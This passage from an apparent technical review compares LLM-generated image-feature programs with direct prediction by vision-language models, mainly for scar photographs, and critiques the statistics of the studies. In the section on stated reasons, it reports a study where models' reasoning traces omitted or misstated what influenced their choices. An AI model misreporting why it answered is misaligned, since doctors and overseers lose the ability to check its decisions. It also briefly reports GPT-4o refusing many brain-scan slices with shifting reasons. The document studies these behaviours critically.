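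Fettahoğlu and colleagues describe a more direct comparison between images and named features, a 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.4 classify 202 thyroid nodules. The model was right 73.8% of the time from the ultrasound image alone, 84.2% from a list of features that clinicians had recorded, and 84.2% from both together. This supports separating the description of an image from the final decision, but the descriptions came from clinicians. Code would have to extract the same features from the pixels to get the same benefit.

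A feature program that receives only pixels can't be misled by a patient history, though the lighting can still mislead it.

### Asking about the same image again

There is little evidence on how often a current model changes its diagnosis when it receives the same image twice. Fettahoğlu and colleagues ran each prompt once per image, and later changes to the model or its interface prevented a comparable repeat. In the 2024 brain scan test, GPT-4o refused to answer for 28% of slices after three attempts. It sometimes answered a slice it had previously refused, and its reasons for refusing the same slice varied between attempts. The 2026 ultrasound study reports no such problem.

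An experiment on programming gives some idea of how much newer models vary. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to solve a standard problem 20 times. The problem can be solved equally well with a loop or with recursion, in which a function calls itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 used a loop every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used recursion in 40% of its attempts.

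If a model gives one of two answers with probability p, independent attempts agree with probability

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two independent attempts agree 52% of the time when p = 0.4 and 82% of the time when p = 0.9. Gemini's 40% comes from choosing between two correct programs, so it doesn't apply to diagnosis, but a hospital could run the same repeated test on its own images.

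Turning off random sampling reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. MedVision's developers found that the language model they used to read other models' replies could give different results on identical hardware, even when it always chose the most likely next word. They traced this to small numerical differences in the software that runs the model. They advise treating the saved outputs as the record, since a rerun may not reproduce them.

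### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Tartaglini and colleagues also tested whether models report what influenced them. They added a picture of a simple coloured shape to the programming problem and told the model to look at it. A red heart made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 switch from a loop to recursion in all 20 attempts. Random noise and a written description of the same kind of picture had little effect.

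When a shape influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice, the model called the shape irrelevant in 71.5% of the reasoning traces it wrote before answering, and gave a technical justification instead. It correctly treated the shape as relevant in only 25%. GPT-5.4 often made the opposite mistake, giving the shape as a reason for its choice in 74.7% of traces where the shape had no effect. When the researchers inserted a picture without mentioning it, GPT-5.4 never referred to the picture in its traces, even when its choices changed substantially.

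The experiment used programming tasks with irrelevant pictures, so the percentages may not apply to medical images. But it shows that an image can influence recent models without them mentioning this in their reasoning. To find out whether an irregular border affected a diagnosis, a doctor would have to change the border in the image and run the model again.

### Tracing the calculation inside the model

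In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons in the internal calculations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A single number inside such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute, called a transcoder, for one component of each of the model's 34 layers. A transcoder imitates the component's output using a large set of features, of which only 48 are active at a time. People then examine the images and words that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

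For one image and prompt, the method holds certain steps of the model fixed, so that the influence of each feature can be added up:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For example, a "hand" feature with an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 to a "five" feature contributes 3 to it. Linking these contributions gives a graph from the image to the answer, which experts simplify by grouping related features.

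Examining a model's internal features can reveal causes that a written explanation might omit. Vision-language models often count five fingers in pictures of six-fingered hands. Yang and colleagues found that features for "hand" strongly activated those for "five", while features for the digit 6 stayed weak. The model had features for visual counting, but the usual association between hands and five could override them. In another experiment, they suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth. The output changed to match, which is evidence that these features affected the answer.

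The account is incomplete, however. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained transcoders on the same model and found that the transcoders missed, on average, about 5% of the variation in each component's output. The transcoders' features were also hard to name. Only 4 of 40,960 responded to a single word or word fragment, and about half responded to between 21 and 100.

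Damianos and colleagues then used the shape of the graphs to predict which answers contained invented details. On 150 answers, their classifier scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They recommend treating the traces as approximations for diagnosing problems and warn against using them alone to certify that a model is safe.

Circuit tracing also takes a lot of computing time and expert labor. Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders for about 60 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Computing the graph for one simple question took 20 minutes on one processor, and collecting the examples needed to interpret about 1,000 features took another 20 processor-hours. Experts then grouped the features by hand. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital couldn't use it on a closed commercial model.

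Neither study traced how a model measures a length or an area, and this would be difficult with Gemma. It resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels and then condenses it into 256 units, each covering a block of about 56 by 56 pixels. Even a perfect trace back to those units would not show exactly where the model placed the edge of a scar, whereas a feature program's mask records a decision for every pixel.

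## Controlled trials on scar photographs

In each of two studies, Wang and Ye tested feature programs and direct prediction on the same scar photographs. Their June 2026 study used 40 photographs, too few to tell the methods apart. Their July study used 600 from three hospitals, and the feature programs classified about 60 more of them correctly than the best alternative did. Neither study tested any of the strongest current vision-language models.

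### What a photograph of a scar can show

According to the Japanese consensus document *Diagnosis and Treatment of Keloids and Hypertrophic Scars* (Ogawa, Akita and colleagues, 2019), clinicians tell keloids from hypertrophic scars by whether they have outgrown the original wound, but many lesions are intermediate in growth and appearance. Pathologists look for thick, evenly stained collagen fibres under a microscope, but nobody knows exactly how much of this collagen separates a keloid from a hypertrophic scar, so their diagnosis may differ from the clinician's. *Keloid and Hypertrophic Scars Are the Result of Chronic Inflammation* raises the possibility that the two are the same disorder, differing in the strength and duration of inflammation. The diagnoses treated as correct in a scar study therefore depend partly on how its doctors chose to separate the two.

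The June prompt named the Vancouver Scar Scale as a source of features, and the July search prioritized sources that describe such scales. *A Review of Scar Scales and Scar Measuring Devices* (Fearmonti, Bond and colleagues, 2010) lists the four items of the Vancouver Scar Scale.

| Item | Scores | Visible in an ordinary photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Vascularity | 0 normal, 1 pink, 2 red, 3 purple | Yes, if the lighting is good |
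| Pigmentation | 0 normal, 1 lighter, 2 darker | Yes, if the lighting is good |
| Pliability | 0 normal, 1 supple, 2 yielding, 3 firm, 4 ropes, 5 contracture | Mostly no, because it requires touch |
| Height | 0 flat, 1 under 2 mm, 2 from 2 to 5 mm, 3 over 5 mm | Only roughly, from shadows |

Colour accounts for only 5 of the scale's 13 points. Clinicians apply the scale by looking at and feeling the scar, according to *Chinese expert consensus on clinical prevention and treatment of scar*. The Patient and Observer Scar Assessment Scale also asks patients about pain and itching, which a camera cannot record.

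The Vancouver scale has a bigger limitation for this task, because it measures how severe a scar is and has no item for whether the scar has outgrown the wound. A program could reproduce every Vancouver score and still not measure the feature that defines a keloid. Ogawa and colleagues describe a scale designed to distinguish keloids from hypertrophic scars. It combines the scar's appearance with risk factors that a photograph doesn't show, such as early age of onset, and a score of 16 or higher suggests a keloid.

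Clinicians' scores also vary. *Advances in intelligent recognition and diagnosis of skin scar images* (Hu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 49 burn scars in which a single observer's scores on the Vancouver scale had a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. It also cites reliability above 0.90 for instruments such as ultrasound and colour meters. This supports measuring scars by a fixed rule, provided the rule measures the right thing.

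### June 2026: 40 photographs

For the June study, GPT-4 wrote one program from the three-part plastic-surgeon prompt. The program computed four groups of features: colour, texture, shape and composite scores. The photographs showed 20 keloids and 20 hypertrophic scars, and took ten months to collect and label. Wang and Ye used five-fold cross-validation, with only eight photographs in each test fold, and averaged the results over three runs.

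Wang and Ye compared the program with several alternatives. They took ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, two image-recognition networks already trained on everyday photographs, and trained them further on the scar photographs. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, diagnosed each image directly in a single run. A random forest made its diagnoses from handcrafted features, which were standard measurements of colour, texture and shape.

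| Method | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Approximate number correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained from scratch | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 23 |
| GPT-4V, direct prediction | 0.60 ± 0.24 | 24 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 ± 0.13 | 24 |
| Handcrafted features | 0.66 ± 0.20 | 26 |
| Generated features, no medical criteria in the prompt | 0.68 ± 0.16 | 27 |
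| "Random features" | 0.69 ± 0.16 | 28 |
| ScaFE with a random forest | 0.73 ± 0.19 | 29 |

ScaFE's accuracy was 0.04 higher than that of "random features", a difference of fewer than two photographs out of 40. Each fold had eight photographs, so a single photograph changes a fold's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, which helps explain the large standard deviations.

Even ScaFE's lead over GPT-4V, about five photographs, could be luck. The evidence for ScaFE is strongest if it got every photograph right that GPT-4V did, plus five more. Two equally good methods that differed on five photographs would still split them five to zero, in one direction or the other, with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For a difference of two photographs, the same calculation gives 50%.

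The score for "random features" is hard to interpret because Wang and Ye don't define them. If they were numbers unrelated to the photographs, the classifier would be right about half the time and would get 28 or more of the 40 photographs right only about 1% of the time. The features therefore probably contained some information from the images. If so, measurements chosen without medical knowledge did almost as well as those GPT-4 designed. Removing the medical criteria from the prompt lowered the score by only 0.05, or two photographs, so the study provides little evidence that medical knowledge improved the features.

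Wang and Ye also removed each group of features in turn. Accuracy fell to 0.64 without the shape features, 0.70 without colour, 0.71 without texture, and 0.71 without the composite scores. A large effect of shape would fit the clinical definition, since keloids spread and hypertrophic scars don't, but the drop of 0.09 corresponds to fewer than four photographs.

In another test, the researchers reduced the training set from 16 photographs of each condition to as few as 2 and reported no significant drop in accuracy. They also had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 write the program five times each, and all ten average scores fell between 0.72 and 0.74. This suggests that the choice of model and the randomness in writing the code had little effect on the scores. The similarity of the scores doesn't make the accuracy estimate more certain, because every program was tested on scars from the same 40 people.

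For every method, the study reports the same figure for sensitivity as for specificity, which are the shares of correct answers for each of the two conditions. The vision transformer's figure is 0.50 in every fold, and its F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of a model's labels, is 0.34. A classifier that gives every photograph the same label would have an average F1 score of 0.33, but its sensitivity would be 0 or 1 in each fold. The reported figures are therefore probably averages over both conditions. They don't show whether ScaFE was more likely to miss keloids or hypertrophic scars.

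### July 2026: 600 photographs from three hospitals

The July study fixed the main weakness of the first. Three hospitals each supplied 200 photographs, 100 of each condition, with one photograph per patient. Doctors took them between 2020 and 2025, 72% with smartphones and the rest with larger digital cameras.

Two plastic surgeons independently checked the diagnoses in the clinical records, and a third settled any disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 between the first two. If each surgeon used the two labels about equally often, they would agree on half the cases by chance, so

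0.86 = (observed agreement − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50)

which gives an observed agreement of 93%. The surgeons would then have disagreed on about 42 of the 600 patients, so even a specialist would not match the final labels perfectly.

Wang and Ye tested each method on photographs from a hospital that was not used to develop it. They held out all 200 photographs from one hospital and used the 400 from the other two for development, with 320 to train the classifier and 80 to compare programs. They then repeated the whole process with each of the other hospitals held out. The language model, GPT-4.1, restarted its search for a program from scratch each time, so a hospital's scores from one round could not influence the program later tested on that hospital.

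### Feedback without photographs

In each of the three rounds, GPT-4.1 searched the medical literature and wrote four programs, giving every feature a name, a definition, a medical reason and a source. ScaFE removed any feature whose source it couldn't verify and ran the programs locally.

GPT-4.1 received a short report on each program before writing the next four. The report contained:

- whether the program ran, and a general error message if it didn't
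- how many validation photographs of each condition the classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly, with the balanced accuracy
- the size of the table of measurements, and the share of features that were invalid or never changed
- the average SHAP value of each feature over all validation photographs.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 34 of 40 keloids and 30 of 40 hypertrophic scars. GPT-4.1 receives those counts and a balanced accuracy of (34/40 + 30/40) / 2 = 80%. If the average SHAP value is 0.09 for solidity and almost zero for entropy, GPT-4.1 can keep solidity and replace entropy with another feature. It can't identify the 16 misclassified scars or see what they look like.

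This protects the photographs but withholds the most useful information for fixing a program. A programmer with access to the 16 images might see at once that shadows had spoiled several masks. GPT-4.1 could respond to such a fault only through its effect on the scores. A person at the hospital could have inspected the masks between rounds, but the clinicians in this study took no part in the search.

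*Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for brain scans. The scans stay on a local computer, and a language model on a remote server directs existing tools to measure them. The server receives only text, but that text includes results for individual patients, such as lesion volume. ScaFE sends out only totals and averages over a group. This is a practical safeguard, not a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because even totals can reveal something about individuals when the group is very small.

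### Results at an unseen hospital

The scores below are balanced accuracies at the hospital that each method had not encountered during development.

| Method | Average | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaFE | 81.0% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| BiomedCLIP | 71.0% | 72.5% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Derm Foundation | 69.7% | 71.5% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3 | 68.7% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
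| MedGemma 1.5, direct prediction | 66.2% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 65.2% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Handcrafted features | 61.3% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

BiomedCLIP is a neural network trained on 15 million biomedical images and their captions. Derm Foundation specialises in skin, and DINOv3 is a general image network. Wang and Ye left all three unchanged and trained a linear classifier on their outputs.

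Because each hospital had equal numbers of both conditions, balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. ScaFE classified 486 of the 600 patients correctly, compared with 426 for BiomedCLIP. To estimate how much of this 10-point lead could be chance, Wang and Ye drew new samples of patients from each hospital's data 10,000 times and recalculated the difference. The 95% confidence interval was 7.2 to 12.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which patients these hospitals treated. Three hospitals are too few to estimate how much the result would vary at others.

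ScaFE's probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points between the stated confidence and the actual accuracy.

Two control tests make it less likely that duplicate patients or some other leak between the development and test data made the task easy. A network with random weights scored 51.2%, and classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses averaged 50.0%. A leak would probably have raised these scores. They contrast with the unexplained 0.69 for "random features" in June.

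The comparison with direct prediction is less informative because MedGemma 1.5 has only 4 billion parameters and received no labelled scars, while ScaFE's classifier learned from 400. BiomedCLIP is a fairer comparison because its linear classifier was trained on the same labelled photographs, but it isn't a vision-language model that answers in text. Wang and Ye also tried up to 12 settings for each trained baseline, to match ScaFE's 12 programs. Training BiomedCLIP's whole network on the scars might have raised its score or, with so few photographs, lowered it.

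A larger hosted model might have done much better than MedGemma. The July study used only vision-language models that could run inside the hospital, whereas the June study had sent anonymised images to GPT-4V. The July study therefore shows that ScaFE beat a small local model, but not how it compares with the best hosted ones. Shiraishi, Miyamoto and colleagues tested chat models on the same two conditions in *The Potential of Chat-Based Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Wang and Ye summarise the result as low accuracy. However, the ultrasound results in the previous section suggest that direct prediction has improved considerably since then.

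### Where the improvement came from

Handcrafted features scored 61.3%, almost 20 points below ScaFE, although both approaches use ordinary image-processing code and a random forest. Replacing a neural network with readable measurements was therefore not enough to produce the gain. Wang and Ye removed parts of the search to find out what produced it.

| Version of ScaFE | Balanced accuracy | Change |
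|---|---|---|
| Full search | 81.0% | |
| No SHAP values in the feedback | 78.2% | −2.8 |
| No literature search | 76.1% | −4.9 |
| No feedback on predictions | 74.4% | −6.6 |
| One round only | 73.8% | −7.2 |
| Feedback shuffled between programs | 72.9% | −8.1 |

The shuffled version is the most informative. GPT-4.1 still wrote programs in three rounds and received real reports, but each report might belong to a different program from the same round. Most of the programs still ran, yet accuracy was slightly lower than after a single round. Extra attempts and error fixes therefore can't explain the improvement, which required matching each program with its own scores.

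After a single round, the method already beat BiomedCLIP by 2.8 points and the handcrafted features by 12.5. This may be because a generated program can compare a scar with nearby healthy skin, as the June program did, while an ordinary colour histogram changes with the lighting. The main paper doesn't list the measurements in the winning programs, so a reader can't check this explanation. The omission is notable because the method's main attraction is that people can read the programs it produces.

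The literature search contributed 4.9 points, or about 29 patients. This is better evidence that medical knowledge helps than the two-photograph difference in June. It doesn't show that each feature worked because of the sources, since removing the search also changed the model's prompt for writing the code.

Wang and Ye then kept the selected programs and changed only the classifier. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors, reached 80.4%, close to the random forest's 81.0%. Its results varied more between repeated searches, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 1.1 for the random forest. The measurements therefore seem to matter more than the choice between these two classifiers.

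### Fewer labelled photographs

Wang and Ye repeated the whole search with smaller development sets. Reusing a program designed with all 400 photographs would have given ScaFE an unfair advantage, because the program would already reflect feedback from the photographs left out of the smaller sets.

| Development photographs | ScaFE's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 75.8% |
| 200 | 78.4% |
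| 300 | 79.8% |
| 400 | 81.0% |

With 40 photographs, ScaFE scored slightly higher than BiomedCLIP did with 400. This could be a large saving for a hospital that has to pay specialists to label every image.

ScaFE's lead over BiomedCLIP shrank only slightly with more data, from 11.8 points with 40 photographs to 10.0 with 400. Over that range, ScaFE improved by 9.0 points and BiomedCLIP by 10.8. The results show that ScaFE had better features at every dataset size.

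The 72.0% score with 40 photographs is also surprising given how little feedback the search had. An 80/20 split leaves about eight photographs for validation, four of each condition, so one changed prediction moves the balanced accuracy by 12.5 points, and choosing between four programs is mostly guesswork. Much of the score probably came from the code GPT-4.1 wrote before it received any feedback, which would fit the 73.8% from a single round with all the data.

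### Working code, cited sources and valid measurements

The share of programs that met ScaFE's requirements for running rose from 66.7% in the first round to 95.0% in the last. Three held-out hospitals, five repeated searches and four programs per round would give 60 programs in each round, so these figures correspond to 40 and 57 working programs. A hospital that used a single first-round program without checking it would have had a one in three chance of it failing. These failures are easy to catch because the code crashes, runs too long or returns unusable numbers.

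The share of programs that passed the evidence check rose from 70.0% (42 of 60) to 91.7% (55 of 60). Wang and Ye also report that all the features in the final programs had valid sources, which the filter guarantees by deleting every feature without one.

Experts reviewed the links between the sources and the features and judged them clinically reasonable. But Wang and Ye do not report comparing the generated masks with outlines drawn by a person, or the redness scores with colour meter readings. Fearmonti and colleagues review several handheld instruments that measure redness and pigmentation, so the redness scores could be tested with existing technology.

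Wang and Ye also tested the SHAP rankings. Removing the three features with the highest SHAP values lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, while removing three at random lowered it by 2.1. The rankings therefore identified features that the classifier depended on, whether or not the features' names were accurate.

### Different programs, similar mistakes

Programs from separate searches agreed on 91.4% of predictions, so about 52 of the 600 patients would get a different answer from a different search. A hospital that used a single fixed program would never notice this variation, but those patients' answers would still depend on which search produced the program.

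The agreement also makes it possible to estimate how many mistakes two programs share. With only two possible labels, the programs disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each is wrong about 19% of patients, then

share that both get wrong = (19% + 19% − 8.6%) / 2 = 14.7%

Both programs are wrong about the same 88 or so patients, who account for more than three-quarters of each program's errors. If the errors were independent, both programs would be wrong about only 3.6% of patients. Because the errors overlap so much, letting several programs vote would correct few mistakes. Some of these scars may be intermediate cases or look like the other condition in a photograph. The programs may also share a flaw, such as a common way of finding the mask. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the photographs and masks.

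Another language model wrote programs that averaged 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the method doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4.1 in particular.

Wang and Ye also altered the test photographs to imitate an acquisition shift. They changed the brightness and contrast, compressed the files and added slight blur, all at strengths fixed in advance. Every method got worse. ScaFE was still the most accurate, but its relative loss was similar to the other methods', and Wang and Ye do not claim that it is more robust.

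### From the trial to a clinic

Both studies included only two conditions, in equal numbers. Ogawa and colleagues list several skin tumours that can look like these scars, including squamous cell carcinoma and one form of melanoma, and recommend a biopsy if a doctor suspects a malignant tumour. ScaFE's classifier can give only two answers, so it would label a photograph of a tumour as one kind of scar or the other.

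The mix of patients also affects how far a doctor can trust an answer. Suppose 20% of the scars at a clinic are keloids, the rest are hypertrophic scars, and the classifier correctly identifies 81% of each. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly identify 162 of 200 keloids but misclassify 152 of 800 hypertrophic scars as keloids. Only 162 of its 314 keloid diagnoses, or 52%, would be right, even though its balanced accuracy would still be 81%.

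Wang and Ye intend the system to support a doctor's diagnosis and say it needs testing with clinicians on new patients. The July study doesn't report how accurately doctors would classify the same photographs without the patient's history or a physical examination, so it can't show whether 81% is close to the best possible result from a photograph, or whether a doctor would do better with the program's help.

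### Replications and other medical images

No independent group appears to have replicated either study. Wang and Ye developed the method and ran both evaluations. They write that they archived the literature searches with the code, but the July paper gives no link to the code. Hu and colleagues write that scar photographs are hard to collect and share because lighting and cameras vary widely and the scars may be on private parts of the body. A replication would probably need another hospital's patients or a different condition.

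*Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering* (2026) tests a related idea on six medical image datasets. In its system, AutoMedImg, several language-model agents write image-processing code and revise it in response to validation results. The best classification accuracy was 99%. For outlining structures, the best Dice score was 0.90, where

Dice = 2 × overlapping area / (area of the program's outline + area of the correct outline)

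These results come from tests with five language models and suggest that validation feedback can produce working code for images other than scars. However, they are the best scores across the tests, and they include no comparison between a short list of named measurements and direct prediction.

In one comparison on skin cancer, readable features performed worse. McGill, Khreis and Radaideh (2026), in *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, used 1,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant, from the widely used HAM10000 collection. They wrote a program by hand to follow the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to score a lesion's asymmetry, border, colours and internal structures. The program returned these four scores and a weighted total.

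Classifiers trained on the five numbers reached at most 59.5% accuracy. A small neural network trained on the pixels reached 78.5%, classifying about 38 more of the 200 test photographs correctly. McGill and colleagues attribute the gap to the detail lost in reducing each image to five numbers. The code may also have measured the clinical concepts poorly. For example, the colour score has a maximum of 6, but the program sorts pixels into at most five colour groups, so it can never return a 6.

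The neural networks' results also depended heavily on how McGill and colleagues trained them. EfficientNet-B0, pretrained on everyday photographs, found only 4% of the malignant lesions, even though half the images showed malignant lesions. The small network, trained from scratch on the same lesion photographs, found 86.5%. Comparing the ABCD features with only EfficientNet-B0 would have made them look much better.

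Handwritten features scored about 60% in both this study and the July scar study. ScaFE's much higher score came from generating features and revising them with feedback, which McGill and colleagues didn't try. Another team could apply that method to HAM10000 and compare the result with both networks.

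## Experiments that search for many features or whole programs

The July scar search generated 12 programs for each held-out hospital and kept one. Other researchers have had language models write up to 1,000 features for a single classifier, or develop about 1,500 whole programs by deriving new ones from earlier ones, and used labelled data to choose which to keep.

### Two ways to ask for the next feature

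Poesia and Sampaio call their models LeaPR, short for "learned programmatic representations". Each feature is a short Python function that takes an image and returns one number, and a random forest combines the numbers. They tested two methods of collecting features, F2 and D-ID3.

F2 looks for features that help across the whole dataset. It runs for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Train a random forest on all the features collected so far.
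2. Compute the importance of each feature, meaning how much the splits that use it reduce the mixing of classes.
3. Write a prompt containing the code and importance of the best features and of a few others chosen at random.
4. Ask the language model for ten new features and add those that run without errors.

F2 rescores every feature in every round. If it scored each feature only once, by how much it improved the forest when it was added, the earliest features would keep the highest scores whatever came later, because almost any feature improves a forest that has only two or three features.

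D-ID3 grows a decision tree using features from a language model. The tree starts as one leaf that holds all the training images. At each of 1,000 steps, D-ID3 finds the leaf with the most errors and asks the language model for features that would separate the classes there. It tries these features, along with candidates from earlier nodes on the same branch, and splits the leaf using the feature and threshold that leave the classes least mixed. A forest of 500 trees is then trained on the features that the original tree used.

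One measure of mixing is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is now the share of each class in the leaf instead of each grey level. Suppose a leaf holds 60 images of the digit 8 and 40 of the digit 5. Its entropy is 0.97. A new feature sends 55 eights and 5 fives one way, and 5 eights and 35 fives the other. The two new leaves have entropies of 0.41 and 0.54, with a size-weighted average of 0.47, so the split removes about half of the entropy.

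For a real leaf of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a 30-line function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, meaning ink pixels with only one inked neighbour. The open strokes of a 5 have more loose ends than the closed loops of an 8.

*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) also generates features at the nodes of a tree, but it predicts with the tree itself. A reader can explain a prediction by reading only the functions on one branch, whereas LeaPR's forest uses 500 trees for each prediction.

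### Digits and clothing

Poesia and Sampaio tested LeaPR on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each has ten classes.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (neural network) | 98.8% | 90.94% |
| ResNet-50 (neural network) | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| LeaPR, D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
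| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| LeaPR, D-ID3 with GPT-4o mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |
| LeaPR, F2 with GPT-5 mini | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| LeaPR, F2 with GPT-4o mini | 89.26% | 80.26% |

The best LeaPR model came within about two and a half points of the neural networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A forest trained only on raw pixels came equally close on Fashion-MNIST and was only about three points behind on MNIST. Three of the four LeaPR models did worse than this forest on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the best model's lead over the forest would be 22 images, which could easily be chance.

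Raw pixels work well here because the pictures are only 28 pixels wide and the objects are centred. A single pixel in the middle of a digit can help tell a 0 from an 8. In a photograph of a scar, the pixel in the same position might show scar, healthy skin or background. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of whether generated features could replace a neural network on ordinary photographs.

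Chess gives stronger evidence for computed features. When a forest received only the piece on each square, its predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with those of Stockfish, a leading chess program. With LeaPR's best features and the same 200,000 positions, the correlation was 0.81.

The language models wrote the image features without receiving any images. F2's prompts contained code and importance scores, while D-ID3's contained the tests on the branch and the labels of a few examples, such as "Target: 9". The models therefore had to rely on general knowledge of what digits and clothes look like. For chess, D-ID3 could include the positions themselves in the prompt, because a board is easy to write as text.

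D-ID3 beat F2 with both language models, and Poesia and Sampaio note that its features became more specific as the tree grew. But D-ID3 made ten times as many calls to the language model, and its prompt asked for ten candidates per split. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking about a particular leaf and how much came from having more candidates. D-ID3's runs with GPT-5 mini cost between 50 cents and 5 dollars.

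### What an importance score can miss

Some of the published feature code doesn't match its description. One D-ID3 feature is described as the ratio of edge pixels to all pixels, but the code counts horizontal and vertical changes in brightness separately, so one pixel can count twice and the result can exceed 1. A decision tree can still split on this number, but a reader who relies on the description will misunderstand the split.

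Another function, from an F2 prompt for colour images, is meant to measure the proportion of bright spots. It finds the brightness that 90% of the pixels don't exceed, then returns the share of pixels above it, so the result is about 10% for almost any photograph. The forest still gave this feature an importance of 0.080, compared with an average of 0.100 for the ten features in the prompt. A forest can fit accidental patterns in tiny differences between values, and F2 would then present the useless function to the language model as a reasonably successful example.

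### Breeding programs for satellite images

*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues) searches for whole programs instead of single features. The programs estimate population density, poverty and above-ground biomass (the mass of living plants) from satellite images and, for some tasks, other data such as temperature and the brightness of lights at night.

The search starts with 100 programs written by Llama 3, a small open language model with 8 billion parameters. Each program returns a list of features, and a linear regression turns the list into an estimate. The search then picks pairs of programs, favouring those with smaller errors, and prompts the language model with both programs and their scores to combine them. Sometimes it also prompts the model to change the result further. The search runs for fifteen generations of 100 programs, or about 1,500 in all.

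Before a new program joins the next generation, it goes through two more stages:

- The critic divides the training data by land use, such as forest or housing, and measures the error on each part. It then asks the language model to improve the program where the error is largest.
- The simplifier deletes code that doesn't affect the output, along with any feature whose regression weight is far below the largest one. With a cut-off of 5%, weights of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.1 would lead it to delete the last feature.

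The cut-off makes sense only if the features have similar scales. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its weight 1,000 times smaller without making the distance any less useful.

These programs depend on GRAFT, a neural network that takes a description such as "highway" or "residential building" and returns a mask of the pixels it assigns to that description. As with ViperGPT's muffin detector, the program doesn't show why GRAFT marked those pixels. For population density, the programs also received land-use masks from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. If the deep networks in the comparison used only satellite images, these masks could explain part of the programs' advantage.

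### Results in familiar and new regions

Mall and colleagues tested each method on new locations in the training regions and in a different region. For biomass, they trained in Massachusetts and Maine and also tested in Washington State. The table gives average absolute errors, so lower is better. Population errors are on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Population: familiar | Population: new | Poverty: familiar | Poverty: new | Biomass: familiar | Biomass: new |
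|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the training average | 0.654 | 0.656 | 1.613 | 1.591 | 42.2 | 74.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.728 | 0.711 | 1.229 | 1.257 | 26.3 | 44.2 |
| Small deep network | 0.501 | 0.597 | 1.238 | 1.284 | 30.7 | 35.3 |
| Large deep network | 0.484 | 0.512 | 1.170 | 1.344 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| One generated program (average of five) | 0.537 | 0.641 | 1.525 | 1.510 | 38.8 | 55.1 |
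| Random search | 0.512 | 0.630 | 1.277 | 1.418 | 29.4 | 42.3 |
| DiSciPLE | 0.378 | 0.443 | 1.077 | 1.134 | 24.8 | 31.1 |

DiSciPLE had the lowest error in every column except biomass in the familiar region, where the large deep network did better. In Washington State, DiSciPLE had the lower biomass error, because the network's error rose by 67% and DiSciPLE's by 25%.

Population density shows the opposite pattern. DiSciPLE's error rose by 17% in the new region and the large network's by 6%, but DiSciPLE's remained lower because it was more accurate to begin with. There was only one new region per problem, so it is hard to know which pattern is more typical.

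Even the best population estimates, with an error of 0.378, were rough. If the errors are in base-10 logarithms, like the published maps, these estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 3.0 for the large network.

The advantage also shrank on harder problems. On a wider set of 34 measures such as age and education, DiSciPLE's average error was 0.816 in familiar regions, compared with 0.858 for always predicting the average. In new regions the figures were 0.875 and 0.894. Satellite images may contain too little information about these measures for any program to do much better.

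Mall and colleagues also gave a PhD student who studies biomass the same information through a user interface. After about an hour and a half of revisions, the student's best program had an error of 37.7 in the familiar region and 53.2 in the new one, only slightly better than the average program that the language model wrote in a single attempt. The result shows how much time a search can save a researcher, but one student's short session can't represent what experts could achieve. Mall and colleagues say that experts would normally spend many days on such a program.

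### What the language model knows

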